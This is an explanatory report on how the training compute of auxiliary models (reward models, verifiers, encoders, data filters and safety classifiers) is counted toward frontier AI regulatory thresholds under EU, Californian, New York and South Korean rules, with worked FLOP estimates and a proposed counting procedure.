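# Counting the training compute of reward models, verifiers, encoders and classifiers in frontier AI training

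## What auxiliary models do and how training compute is measured

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers perform to train an AI model. Regulators use it as a rough proxy for capability because models trained with more compute have generally performed better, and because developers can estimate it before training begins. It is harder to determine for a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, because the developer also trains other models or uses existing ones to do things like sort web pages, convert photographs into numbers and grade the frontier model's answers. An *auxiliary model* is a separately trained model that helps to build, supply data to, score or guard the *main model*, the one whose training compute is being counted.

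Some laws use training compute as a threshold. Under European Union law, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 operations (Erben, Negele and colleagues, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2025). California's threshold is 10^26 operations, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). South Korea uses the same number as one criterion among several, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

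### The training pipeline

Work on a large language model starts with choosing text. A web crawl yields far more pages than a developer wants, many of them spam or near-copies, so the developer uses a *data-filtering classifier* to score the documents and then decides which to keep. The classifier is usually small, but it processes a great deal of text. It affects the released model only through the choice of text, and none of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also known as weights) end up in that model.

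Next, pretraining adjusts the main model's parameters so that it better predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens. In the simplest case, pretraining uses no auxiliary model.

To accept pictures or sound, the model also needs an *encoder*, a network that turns images or audio into vectors (lists of numbers) that a language model can read. Erben and colleagues describe training a separate model for each kind of input and fusing them before release, training everything together, or adding the new ability while keeping parts of an existing model frozen, with their parameters fixed. Training everything together involves no auxiliary model, because the encoder isn't trained separately. A separately trained encoder ships with the main model, unlike the other auxiliary models in the pipeline, which normally don't, because it is needed whenever a user uploads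 a photograph.

Connecting a ready-made image encoder to a ready-made language model can take very little new training. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) freezes both models and trains only an adapter of about 50 million parameters between them.

Fine-tuning then trains the main model on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically questions with good answers. This stage can take little compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024, Erben and colleagues estimate that it took about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, though they had to guess the batch size. Auxiliary models often write or grade the examples. For Tülu 405B, from the Allen Institute for AI, the model itself and a pool of outside models answered a set of prompts, and another capable model, whose weights are not part of Tülu, graded the answers. The developers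 then paired useful answers with less useful ones and trained Tülu on the pairs.

In reinforcement learning, the main model trains on its own attempts at a task, called *rollouts*. In each rollout, it writes an answer or carries out a sequence of actions. The rollout is then scored, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. A *reward model* gives an answer a numerical score, usually after training on people's judgements of which answers are better. A *generative verifier* is a language model that writes out reasoning about an answer before it gives a verdict or score. Some tasks need neither. For example, an ordinary program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution.

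Some reinforcement learning methods also train a *value model*, or critic or value function, alongside the main model to predict future reward. Training then reinforces rollouts that earn more than predicted. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) gives value functions and reward models as its examples of auxiliary models. Developers normally leave reward models, verifiers and value models out of the release because users of the finished model don't need them.

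The share of compute used for post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, has changed quickly. Erben and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 20 percent for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, and add that they would probably not have expected this a year earlier. More rollouts also require more scoring, so the compute used to run reward models and verifiers tends to grow along with the main model's share.

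In the last stage, deployment, a *safety classifier* screens user inputs and the main model's outputs for harmful content. It runs alongside the main model and has its own weights. Customers of an online service get both, probably without noticing, while someone who downloads an open model gets the classifier only if the developer publishes it too.

### FLOP and the two ways of counting them

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as the addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running sum. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a database of AI models, counts each multiply-add as two FLOP. Epoch AI and the European Commission both ignore precision, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one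 on 32-bit numbers.

Training compute is a total number of operations, not a speed. The abbreviation FLOP can cause confusion because chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), for example, mistakenly describes the EU measure as a cumulative number of "floating point operations per second". Nvidia's H100, a processor common in AI data centres, peaks at close to 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit format. At that speed, a single H100 would need more than 300 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

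**Counting from the model.** A forward pass, in which the network turns an input into an output, takes about one multiply-add, or 2 FLOP, per parameter per token. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change to reduce the error. The backward pass takes about 4 FLOP per parameter per token, because one multiply-add carries the error signal back to the preceding layer and another computes the change to the parameter. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

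Training: FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Forward passes alone: FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

The European Commission gives the example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Running the finished model over the same text would take a third as much, about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The formula counts a token each time it passes through the model, so another of the Commission's examples, which repeats 61 billion tokens 164 times, counts as 10 trillion tokens.

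The shortcut omits part of the compute used by attention, the mechanism by which a token uses information from the tokens before it, and that part grows with the length of the text. This makes little difference for Llama 3.1 405B, where Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the shortcut and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. But only about 5 percent of that model's training used very long texts, and they recommend more detailed formulas where training happens mainly on sequences of more than 100,000 tokens. This could include reinforcement learning with very long rollouts.

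Two kinds of architecture need a correction. One is the *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each token passes through only some of the network's parts, so the formula should include only the parameters active for that token. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, lists Qwen3.8, an open-weight model with 2.4 trillion total parameters and 95 billion active. Each training token therefore takes about 5.7 × 10^11 FLOP, and using the total parameter count would give a figure about 25 times too high.

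Frozen parameters also need fewer than 6 FLOP each per token. They still take part in the forward pass and may have to carry the error signal back, but training doesn't compute updates for them, which saves 2 FLOP. Erben and colleagues therefore use 4 FLOP per frozen parameter per token. That figure applies when the frozen part lies between the error and the parameters being trained. A frozen encoder at the input end, followed by a trainable adapter, needs only the 2 FLOP of the forward pass because the error signal doesn't have to travel back through it.

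In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, when the frozen language model has 32 billion parameters, each token requires about 1.3 × 10^11 FLOP in the language model and at most 3 × 10^8 in the adapter. The frozen parameters therefore account for more than 99 percent of the compute in those two parts.

**Counting from the hardware.** The other method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

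FLOP = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips actually achieve. They lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other. For a language model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time, the European Commission assumes a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50 percent, which gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The 50 percent is uncertain. It is at the top of the 30 to 50 percent range that Epoch AI gives as typical for large training runs, and at 30 percent the same chip time would yield only about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The peak speed must also match the number format in use. Chips typically run twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit format, so reading the wrong line of the data sheet puts the estimate off by a factor of two.

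Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Epoch AI counts from the model whenever it has the details, because this avoids guessing utilisation. But Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method to regulators, because it is simple, works for any training technique and doesn't reveal the developer's design. They acknowledge that chip time gives only one total for everything that ran on the chips, which is a weakness for measuring auxiliary models. If a reward model and the main model share a cluster, the hardware method cannot separate their compute, while counting from the models can.

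### Own training, inherited and running compute

"The compute of a reward model" can mean three things. *Own training compute* is the operations used to train the auxiliary model itself, excluding those used to train any pretrained model it started from. *Inherited compute* is the operations used earlier to train that pretrained model, perhaps at another company. *Running compute* is the operations used to run the auxiliary model, for instance to score rollouts or filter documents.

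The gaps between them are large. In a hypothetical but realistic case, a developer takes an 8-billion-parameter language model already pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, trains it into a reward model on 1 billion tokens of compared answers, and uses it to score 100 billion tokens of rollouts.

| Cost | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited compute | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
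| Own training compute | 6 × 8 billion × 1 billion | 4.8 × 10^19 |
| Running compute | 2 × 8 billion × 100 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 |

Here the running compute is about 33 times the own training compute, and the inherited compute is 15,000 times as large. A published figure is therefore of little use until one knows which cost it covers. Epoch AI, for example, includes pretrained base models in a model's training total and records fine-tuning in a separate column. A reader who took the total for this reward model and entered it as own training compute would be wrong by four orders of magnitude. (Whether inherited compute should count towards the main model at all is a separate question from its size.)

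Auxiliary models also run at different times. A data-filtering classifier runs before pretraining starts, so its running compute is known early. A value model is trained and run in the same reinforcement learning loop, so its training and running often share the same chips. A safety classifier may run a little during development, but most of its running compute accumulates after release, with each user request, so the total is not final when the developer adds up the main model's training compute.

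## Which auxiliary models existing rules count

Under European Union guidance, developers need not count the compute used to train reward models. The guidance leaves open whether to count the compute used to run them, which is often the larger amount. The frontier AI laws of California and New York contain no rule for auxiliary models. Two unofficial conventions, one from an industry body and one from Epoch AI, cover jointly trained parts, pretrained components or safety classifiers, but not reward models.

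### The European Union's rule

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and adds duties for the most capable ones, which it treats as posing systemic risk. The 10^25 threshold applies to the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model, but the article containing it doesn't specify what that amount includes. Recital 111, in the act's preamble, includes computation for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by a model). Recitals guide how an EU law is interpreted but aren't themselves binding.

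Most of the detail comes from an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission considers a complete list of what counts impossible because training methods vary and change quickly, so it starts from a general rule. A provider, roughly the company that puts a model on the market under its own name, should account for "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities".

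Under this rule, the compute used to train existing weights clearly counts if a developer builds those weights into the main model. The Commission's examples are merging or averaging the weights of several models and starting training from existing weights. A pretrained image encoder that becomes part of the main model fits the same wording, although the annex doesn't mention encoders.

The provider should also count the forward passes that generated synthetic data, including those for discarded samples, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a model generates 100 samples and the provider trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the provider needed all of them to find the 10.

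The annex also lists examples of compute that a provider need not include:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour)
- research and failed experiments that help the model only through lessons humans learn from them
- training the parent models used in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs
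- training auxiliary models "such as value functions or reward models"
- repeating calculations to save memory.

The exemption for auxiliary models mentions only their training. For the hypothetical reward model in the previous section, it removes only about 3 percent of the compute used for the model's own training and running. It probably also removes the much larger compute inherited from the pretrained model it started from, since that compute also helped train the reward model, and none of the reward model's weights end up in the main model. This is an inference, because the annex doesn't address the pretrained models that auxiliary models start from.

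The exemption applies "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model" (the model whose compute the provider is counting). This is hard to reconcile with the general rule that providers should include any compute that directly contributes to updating the concerned model's parameters. Suppose a developer trains the concerned model to grade answers as well as write them. The general rule includes the compute for learning to grade, because that training updates the model's parameters, but the exemption excludes it.

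No conflict arises if the developer copies the main model and trains the copy as a reward model, because the copy's updates never reach the original. It is harder when a single network both writes answers and predicts reward, because one backward pass trains it for both tasks and the developer has no clear way to divide the compute between them. Counting all of it is safer and usually adds little to the total, since the part that only predicts reward can be as small as one extra output layer.

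For **models without systemic risk**, the European Commission defines training compute more narrowly, as the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". This definition affects a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Training compute above that level is one of two signs that a model is general-purpose, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The other is the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video.

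The narrow definition excludes generating synthetic data, and presumably running data filters, because neither updates the main model's parameters. Reward models are harder to classify because their scores are used to calculate each update. The definition could also affect a company that modifies someone else's model. Such a company normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and it could more easily stay below that threshold if it left out the compute used for scoring.

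However, a developer can't use the narrow definition to show that a model is below 10^25 FLOP, because the cumulative amount applies in deciding whether a model poses systemic risk.

### What the European text leaves open

The Commission's text doesn't settle whether running a reward model during training counts, so any answer is an inference. The study by Erben and colleagues can't settle it either, because it doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's position, even though the Commission's Joint Research Centre published it.

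The better reading is that the compute used to run reward models counts. Reward scores determine which behaviour training reinforces, so producing them contributes to the main model's capabilities in the general rule's sense. The treatment of distillation supports this reading, because a developer need not count the parent model's training but should count its forward passes when they generate non-public training data. If the exemption for reward models follows the same pattern, it covers their training but not their forward passes.

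The example of the 100 samples also supports this reading, though less directly. In practice, a reward model often picks the best 10. If generating the 90 rejected samples counts because it was necessary to obtain the other 10, the scoring should count for the same reason. A developer could reply that the Commission mentioned only generating the samples, although it must have known that selecting them also takes compute. The developer could add that a reward model produces a number, not text on which the main model trains. But the Commission wrote the general rule because its examples couldn't cover everything, so the omission of scoring from this one is weak evidence for an exemption.

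**Generative verifiers.** The words "such as" leave room for other auxiliary models in the exemption, so it probably covers the training of a verifier. Running compute depends on what the developer does with the output:

- If the verifier's written reasoning becomes non-public training data for the main model, it is synthetic data and the compute counts under the explicit rule.
- If the developer uses only the verdict, as a reward, the position is the same as for a reward model.
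- If the verifier only grades the finished model in an evaluation, the work is diagnostic and need not count.

One verifier may do all of these jobs in the same project, so a provider needs to know how much compute went into each.

Training a data-filtering classifier is probably exempt too, although a filter is less similar to a value function than a reward model is, since those two both belong to reinforcement learning. The general rule probably includes running the filter over the training documents. A developer filters data to get a better model, and elsewhere in the guidelines the European Commission lists "data curation and processing techniques" among the things that may affect a model's capabilities. A filter adds nothing to the documents it keeps, just as the reward model that picks 10 samples out of 100 adds nothing to those samples. This similarity weakens the main argument against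 counting the filter, which is that it leaves the documents unchanged.

The exemption for research can also cover some filtering work. A developer may train several small models on differently filtered data to see which filter works best, then use that filter on the full collection. The small models contribute only the finding about which filter is best, so their compute is exempt if humans draw that conclusion. If software chooses the filter automatically from the results, the exemption's wording fits less well. The Commission also exempts public synthetic data, because a provider may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. A similar argument would exempt the filtering that somebody else did on a public collection before the developer downloaded it.

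A safety classifier that only screens the use of a deployed model almost certainly doesn't count. It runs after deployment, while the recital concerns activities before deployment, and blocking a harmful request doesn't make the main model more capable. The act also distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which consists of a model and further components such as a user interface. A separate screening classifier is naturally one of those components. But if the developer also uses the classifier to score rollouts, it is acting as a reward model, and the compute used to run it for that purpose should be treated like a reward model's.

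These questions can decide a model's legal status. Take a hypothetical model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, 1.2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning updates and 0.4 × 10^24 of rollout generation. The total is 9.6 × 10^24, just below the threshold. If a large verifier judges each rollout several times and uses another 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, counting it raises the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The model is then legally presumed to pose systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The notification should include the compute estimate, to two significant figures, and how the provider reached it. A provider that leaves out the verifier would be wise to disclose that choice in the notification.

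### From the draft to the current text

The final guidelines differ from the European Commission's April 2025 consultation draft in ways that matter for auxiliary models. The draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), counted activities that were part of training or fed directly into it, such as pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and synthetic data generation. It excluded activities before the large pretraining run, such as prototyping, smaller test runs and the search for good training settings. It also excluded techniques that improve a model only while it is in use.

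The draft's rules on counting compute mention neither data curation nor distillation teachers, contrary to reports that it counted both. The draft also left unclear whether developers should count filters. It excluded activities before pretraining, which is when filtering normally happens. But filtering arguably feeds directly into training, and the draft counted synthetic data, which can also be generated before pretraining.

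The draft's list did not include reward models either. But it did include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually begins by training a reward model on people's preferences, so a natural reading of the draft would have counted that training. In the final text, the Commission explicitly exempted it, along with the training of parent models used for distillation.

The final text also dropped the cut-off at the start of pretraining. The test is now whether compute contributed to the model's capabilities, which strengthens the case for counting the compute used to run filters. The Commission added the exemption for publicly accessible synthetic data. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, lists the examples of excluded compute among the notable changes.

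The final guidelines also changed when providers should estimate compute. The draft called for providers to estimate their pretraining compute before the large pretraining run and monitor the rest as they went, on the grounds that pretraining still made up the vast majority of the total. Under the final guidelines, the provider should estimate the whole cumulative amount before that run begins. If the compute used to run reward models and verifiers counts, the provider has to forecast months ahead how many rollouts they will score. It must then keep monitoring the total, even after release, because further development by the same provider is part of the same model's lifecycle.

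The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, the day Euronews published *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The July 2025 counting rules still appear to be current. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the changes summarised in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mostly concern deadlines and duties for high-risk AI systems, and none concerns how compute is counted. The law firm dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to both 28 April and 18 July 2026. This looks like an error rather than evidence of a new version, since the firm's description matches the text the Commission published on 18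 July 2025.

Technical standards could eventually provide a more precise method. But the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament has since updated.

The threshold itself has attracted more attention than the method of counting. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 figure, but that it had not committed to doing so by April 2026. Bertuzzi also reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months. Many of them will probably pass it by a wide margin, in which case counting a reward model's compute won't change their status.

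### California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53 counts both integer and floating-point operations toward its 10^26 threshold. The total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The statute lists no exclusions and doesn't mention synthetic data, reward models or any other auxiliary model.

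The statute's mention of reinforcement learning can plausibly be read in two ways. On the narrower reading, the developer counts the operations that modify the main model, and possibly the rollouts needed for them. On the broader reading, the developer counts everything that runs as part of reinforcement learning, including the reward model's forward passes. The statute refers to computing "for" reinforcement learning, which slightly favours the broader reading, but a developer could defend either. Training a reward model beforehand is further removed from the main model's reinforcement learning, since it modifies a different model.

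The California total probably excludes filters and safety classifiers. A filter runs before the original training run, and neither a filter nor a separate safety classifier modifies an existing foundation model. Training that connects an encoder to a language model looks like a material modification, but it is unclear from the statute whether the encoder's earlier training is part of the "original training run".

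In its final form, New York's RAISE Act, like California's law, has no specific rule for reward models, verifiers, encoders or classifiers. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves its compute threshold to a decree. The act refers to the cumulative compute used for training but doesn't mention auxiliary models. Unlike the EU and California rules, it attaches the safety duties to AI systems, not models. A safety classifier that ships with a chatbot is plainly part of the system, so it is harder to argue that the classifier should be treated separately. The Ministry of Science and ICT covers how to measure cumulative compute in separate safety guidelines. A developer preparing a Korean figure should start from those, because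 the act alone doesn't provide a method.

### Two conventions outside the law

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Measuring Training Compute* recommends deciding what to count by whether developers have trained the parts of a model together. If a developer combines several independently trained models and then trains the result further to integrate them, the combination is one model and all the resulting computation counts. If the parts have never trained together, each is a separate model with its own total, even when customers use them as one product. The Forum's example is a chat model with a separate safety-filtering model.

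For an encoder, the Forum's test usually gives the same result as the EU guidelines. The two could differ if a developer connected an encoder to a language model without further training, since the EU wording requires only that existing weights become part of the new model. The Forum's test has a borderline case when a developer freezes both models and trains a small adapter between them. The developer trains the combination to integrate it, which suggests that the whole counts, but almost none of the parameters change.

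The Forum makes no specific recommendation on reward models, verifiers or data filters. A reward model never becomes part of the main model, so a developer following the Forum's principles would probably report its training separately, if at all. The Forum also excludes discarded versions and branches of a model, because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. That reasoning would be a poor basis for excluding the compute used to run reward models, because their scores help shape the final model's weights.

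Epoch AI, by contrast, aims to compare many models using public information. Its totals include the training of pretrained base models, so an encoder's earlier training counts when the encoder is part of the main model. The published method has no rule for reward models, verifiers or filters, and developers seldom release enough information to estimate their compute. The omission matters less in a database than in a legal filing. Even Epoch AI's highest confidence grade allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction, so an auxiliary model that adds a few percent would fall within that margin.

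### The rules compared

In the table, "counted" and "not counted" are based on a rule's wording, while "probably" marks an inference where the rule doesn't address the case. The EU column uses the cumulative amount of compute that is compared with the 10^25 threshold, and "not counted" there means a provider doesn't have to include the compute. South Korea has no column because its act doesn't address any of these cases and the counting method is in the ministry's guidelines.

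| Auxiliary model | EU guidelines | California and New York | Frontier Model Forum | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder built into the main model: earlier training | Counted | Silent | Counted if the combination trains further | Counted |
| Reward or value model: own training | Not counted | Silent | Silent; probably not counted | Silent |
| Reward or value model: running during training | Silent; probably counted | Silent | Silent | Silent |
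| Generative verifier: own training | Silent; probably not counted | Silent | Silent; probably not counted | Silent |
| Generative verifier: running, with only the verdict used | Silent; probably counted | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Generative verifier: running, with its text used as non-public training data | Counted | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Data-filtering classifier: own training | Silent; probably not counted | Silent; probably not counted | Silent; probably not counted | Silent |
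| Data-filtering classifier: running | Silent; probably counted | Silent; probably not counted | Silent | Silent |
| Separate safety classifier: training, and running after release | Silent; probably not counted | Silent; probably not counted | Not counted | Silent |

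## Deciding whether an auxiliary model should count

Existing rules leave open most questions about reward models, verifiers and data filters, but a developer still has to report one number in its filing. In most of these cases, the developer should count the compute used to run an auxiliary model but not the compute used to train it. The two main exceptions are auxiliary models whose weights ship with the main model and those that keep learning from the main model during training. For these, the developer should count the training compute too.

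### A procedure for open cases

An explicit rule comes first. The EU exemption for training reward models and value functions, for instance, applies whatever the steps below would give. Where no rule decides the case, a developer can work through five questions:

1. **Are its weights in the released model?** If yes, count all the compute that trained them, including inherited compute, and stop. If no, go on.
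2. **Does its output feed the main model's weight updates?** If no, leave the auxiliary model out and stop. Choosing or writing training data counts as feeding the updates.
3. **Does that output depend on the main model's current state?** If yes, count the running compute. If no, count the running compute only if the developer used it to make or select training data that isn't public.
4. **Could other models use the auxiliary model as it stands?** If yes, leave out its own training compute. If it has to keep learning from the main model to stay useful, count the training it receives while that goes on.
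5. **Does it serve only safety?** If the developer can show in writing that it does nothing for capability, leave it out. Otherwise keep the answers from steps 3 and 4.

The procedure has no legal force. It is based mainly on the study that Erben and colleagues wrote for the EU's Joint Research Centre, but for reusable data it follows the European Commission's general rule instead.

### Weights in the released model

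Weights released as part of a model contribute to what it can do. A model can read a photograph partly because its image encoder was trained, so any compute total meant to indicate the model's capabilities should include the encoder's training. Erben and colleagues would add up the training compute of separately trained components that a developer combines before release.

A serious argument against counting an encoder's training compute applies in the common case where the encoder is free to download. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends that developers count nearly everything they spend but exempt open resources that they obtain free from others. This is partly because records of how people made open models and datasets are often too poor to support a figure, and partly because anyone can download the same resource, so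 it is part of the baseline of what everyone can already do.

The exemption would let a developer publish its own half-finished model and then build on it without counting the compute already used to train it. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the same developer released shortly before the project began, for example within six months. They also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer.

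Casper and colleagues' exemption makes sense if the aim is to measure how much a developer has added to the capabilities that already exist. It fits less well with a threshold like the EU's, which is used to presume what the finished model can do, because a downloaded encoder is as useful to the model as one trained in-house. Poor records make the encoder's compute harder to count, but it can usually be estimated, and Casper and colleagues accept reasonable estimates elsewhere. The procedure therefore counts the encoder.

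The disagreement matters less for an open reward model. Casper and colleagues would exempt the compute used to train the downloaded model, but the developer performs the operations that run it, so those still count.

### Output that feeds the weight updates

Step 2 excludes safety classifiers that screen a finished product and graders that only produce a benchmark score. It keeps reward models, verifiers and data filters, because the main model's weights would have been different without them.

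In doubtful cases, Erben and colleagues include a computation in the total if it either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that are specific to that model and depend on its current state. They call this inclusion by default, though the default only covers computation that contributes directly to updates.

Their clearest case is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned to play Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself. For each move, its neural network proposed continuations and a search explored where they might lead. The search chose a better move than the network alone had, and training then adjusted the network towards that choice. The search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while training on the move took about 10^11, so counting only the weight updates would miss more than 99 percent of the compute.

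The search counts under this test because it produced training examples suited to the network at that stage of training. A board position chosen by an early, weak version of the network would be much less useful for training a different model.

AlphaGo Zero is an easier case than a reward model because its search ran the main model's own network, so there was no separate auxiliary model to count. A reward model is a separate network, possibly from another company. But it has the same place in the training loop as AlphaGo Zero's search, since the update can't happen until something has scored the rollout. It would be odd for the compute total to depend on whose network did the scoring.

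### Dependence on the main model's current state

The harder case in the study is the preference training of Tülu 405B. The developers used *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of answers graded as better and worse, without a separate reward model. For each answer, the method compares the probability assigned by the model in training with that assigned by a frozen reference copy, which is the main model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning.

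Erben and colleagues divide the compute according to what it produced. The prompts, answers, grades and pairs can all help to train other models, so they leave out the compute behind them. The reference copy's probabilities are of no use to any other model, so they count the forward passes that produced them, even though the developers could store the results before training began. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token and the reference copy takes 2, which gives:

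8 × 405 billion parameters × 150 million tokens ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

Training the whole model took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 80,000 times as much as the included part. Even if the excluded answering and grading had taken a hundred times more compute than the included part, they would have added only about 0.1 percent to the total. The preference training still improved the model's average benchmark score, which Erben and colleagues cite as 58.2 with supervised fine-tuning alone and 61.2 with preference training added.

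They also propose a cut-off because such amounts are tiny. Providers would not have to track operations in detail if together they use less than 20 percent of training compute, unless the regulator asked for them. That is generous near a threshold. If the provider also leaves those operations out of its total, a model with a true total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 19 percent of it in small items, would be reported at about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below the EU threshold. The Commission's guidelines have no such cut-off. They accept estimates accurate to within 30 percent, but that margin is for estimation error and does not allow providers to leave out known items.

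Erben and colleagues also group Tülu's own answers with the reusable data, even though these came from the main model after fine-tuning and so depended on its state. One can defend this by noting that the developers collected the answers once, from a fixed snapshot, before preference training started. But the classification then rests on whether the answers can be reused rather than on whether they depended on the model.

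**A reward model trained on the main model's own answers.** Suppose a developer samples answers from the main model, pays people to compare them, trains a reward model on the comparisons, freezes it and starts reinforcement learning.

Training the reward model updates only its own parameters. Its data came from a snapshot of the main model that soon becomes outdated during reinforcement learning. The answer to neither of the study's questions is a clear yes, so the compute used to train the reward model doesn't count. The compute used to run it does, because every score applies to a rollout the main model has just written. For frozen preference models in general, Erben and colleagues also count only the compute used to run them.

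The split holds only while the reward model stays frozen. As reinforcement learning changes the main model, its answers drift away from those the reward model learned to judge, and the scores can become less reliable. A developer may respond by collecting new answers and retraining the reward model, perhaps several times, so that each model shapes the other. Erben and colleagues discuss a similar relationship in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces images or other data, a second tries to tell them from real examples, and each improves because the other does. In that case, they would count the compute used for both training and running.

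By the same reasoning, retraining a reward model during reinforcement learning should count. The start of reinforcement learning is a convenient cutoff for excluding earlier training, because the developer's logs will show the date.

A value model learns from the main model's latest rollouts throughout training, so under the study's test, its training compute would count too. In the EU, however, the exemption for value functions takes precedence over that test.

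### Reuse and double counting

Erben and colleagues treat reusable data much like human-written text. A developer can store it, sell it or train other models on it, so producing it looks more like publishing a dataset than training a model. They also want companies that generate data and companies that buy the same data to be treated alike. They typically exclude data preprocessing, including most filtering, but would count a filter that keeps choosing new data based on the main model's current performance.

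But the same forward passes can fall on either side of this line. *Thomson* (2026) describes how developers further trained an open-weight model for long research tasks. To prepare preference data, they had several open-weight models complete the same partly finished task. For some steps, a judge model scored how well each completion kept to its sources, and the developers stored the best and worst as a pair. They note that offline scoring can use a judge that would take too much compute to run as a reward during reinforcement learning.

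Under the study's test, the compute-intensive offline judge doesn't count, because other models could train on the stored pairs. If the same judge scored the main model's fresh rollouts, it would count. A developer close to a threshold would therefore have a reason to move scoring offline, with little change in what the model learned. The European Commission avoids part of this problem by counting the compute used to generate non-public synthetic data, whether or not anyone could reuse the data. Step 3 of the procedure applies the same rule to scoring and filtering.

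The standard objection to counting reusable work is that it leads to double counting. If a developer filters one dataset and trains four models on it, the compute used for filtering appears in four totals, although the developer filtered the data only once.

*It's All Training* (2026) illustrates the alternative of dividing the compute among models. The developers used 6,145 H100-hours to generate a synthetic text collection and assigned an equal share to each of the four models they trained on it. One of those models, with 600 million parameters, took 843 hours to pretrain, so its share of 1,536 hours brings its total to 2,379 hours. Counting the whole collection would bring the total to 6,988 hours.

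Sharing the compute among models is the right method for research accounting or for estimating energy use across many models, but it works badly for a threshold. Each model learns as much from the collection as it would if no other model used it, yet every additional model reduces every model's share. A model could even drop below a threshold after release because its developer trained another one. Since a threshold applies to one model at a time, the same operations can appear in several models' totals without harm, provided that nobody adds those totals together.

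Shared compute is less of a problem with reward models. Scoring one model's rollouts does nothing for another model, so the compute used to run the reward model can only count toward the model whose rollouts it scores. Several models might share only the compute used to train the reward model, which is another reason to leave that compute out.

### Capability or only safety

If compute spent on safety counts toward a legal threshold, developers have a reason to do less safety work. Casper and colleagues would therefore exempt work done only to reduce risks to society. Their examples are removing child sexual abuse material from training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. Work that also made the model more capable wouldn't qualify, and the developer would have to justify each exemption in a form an auditor could check.

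Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety techniques from the count. Safety work is often hard to separate from capability work, and safety techniques can themselves make a model more capable.

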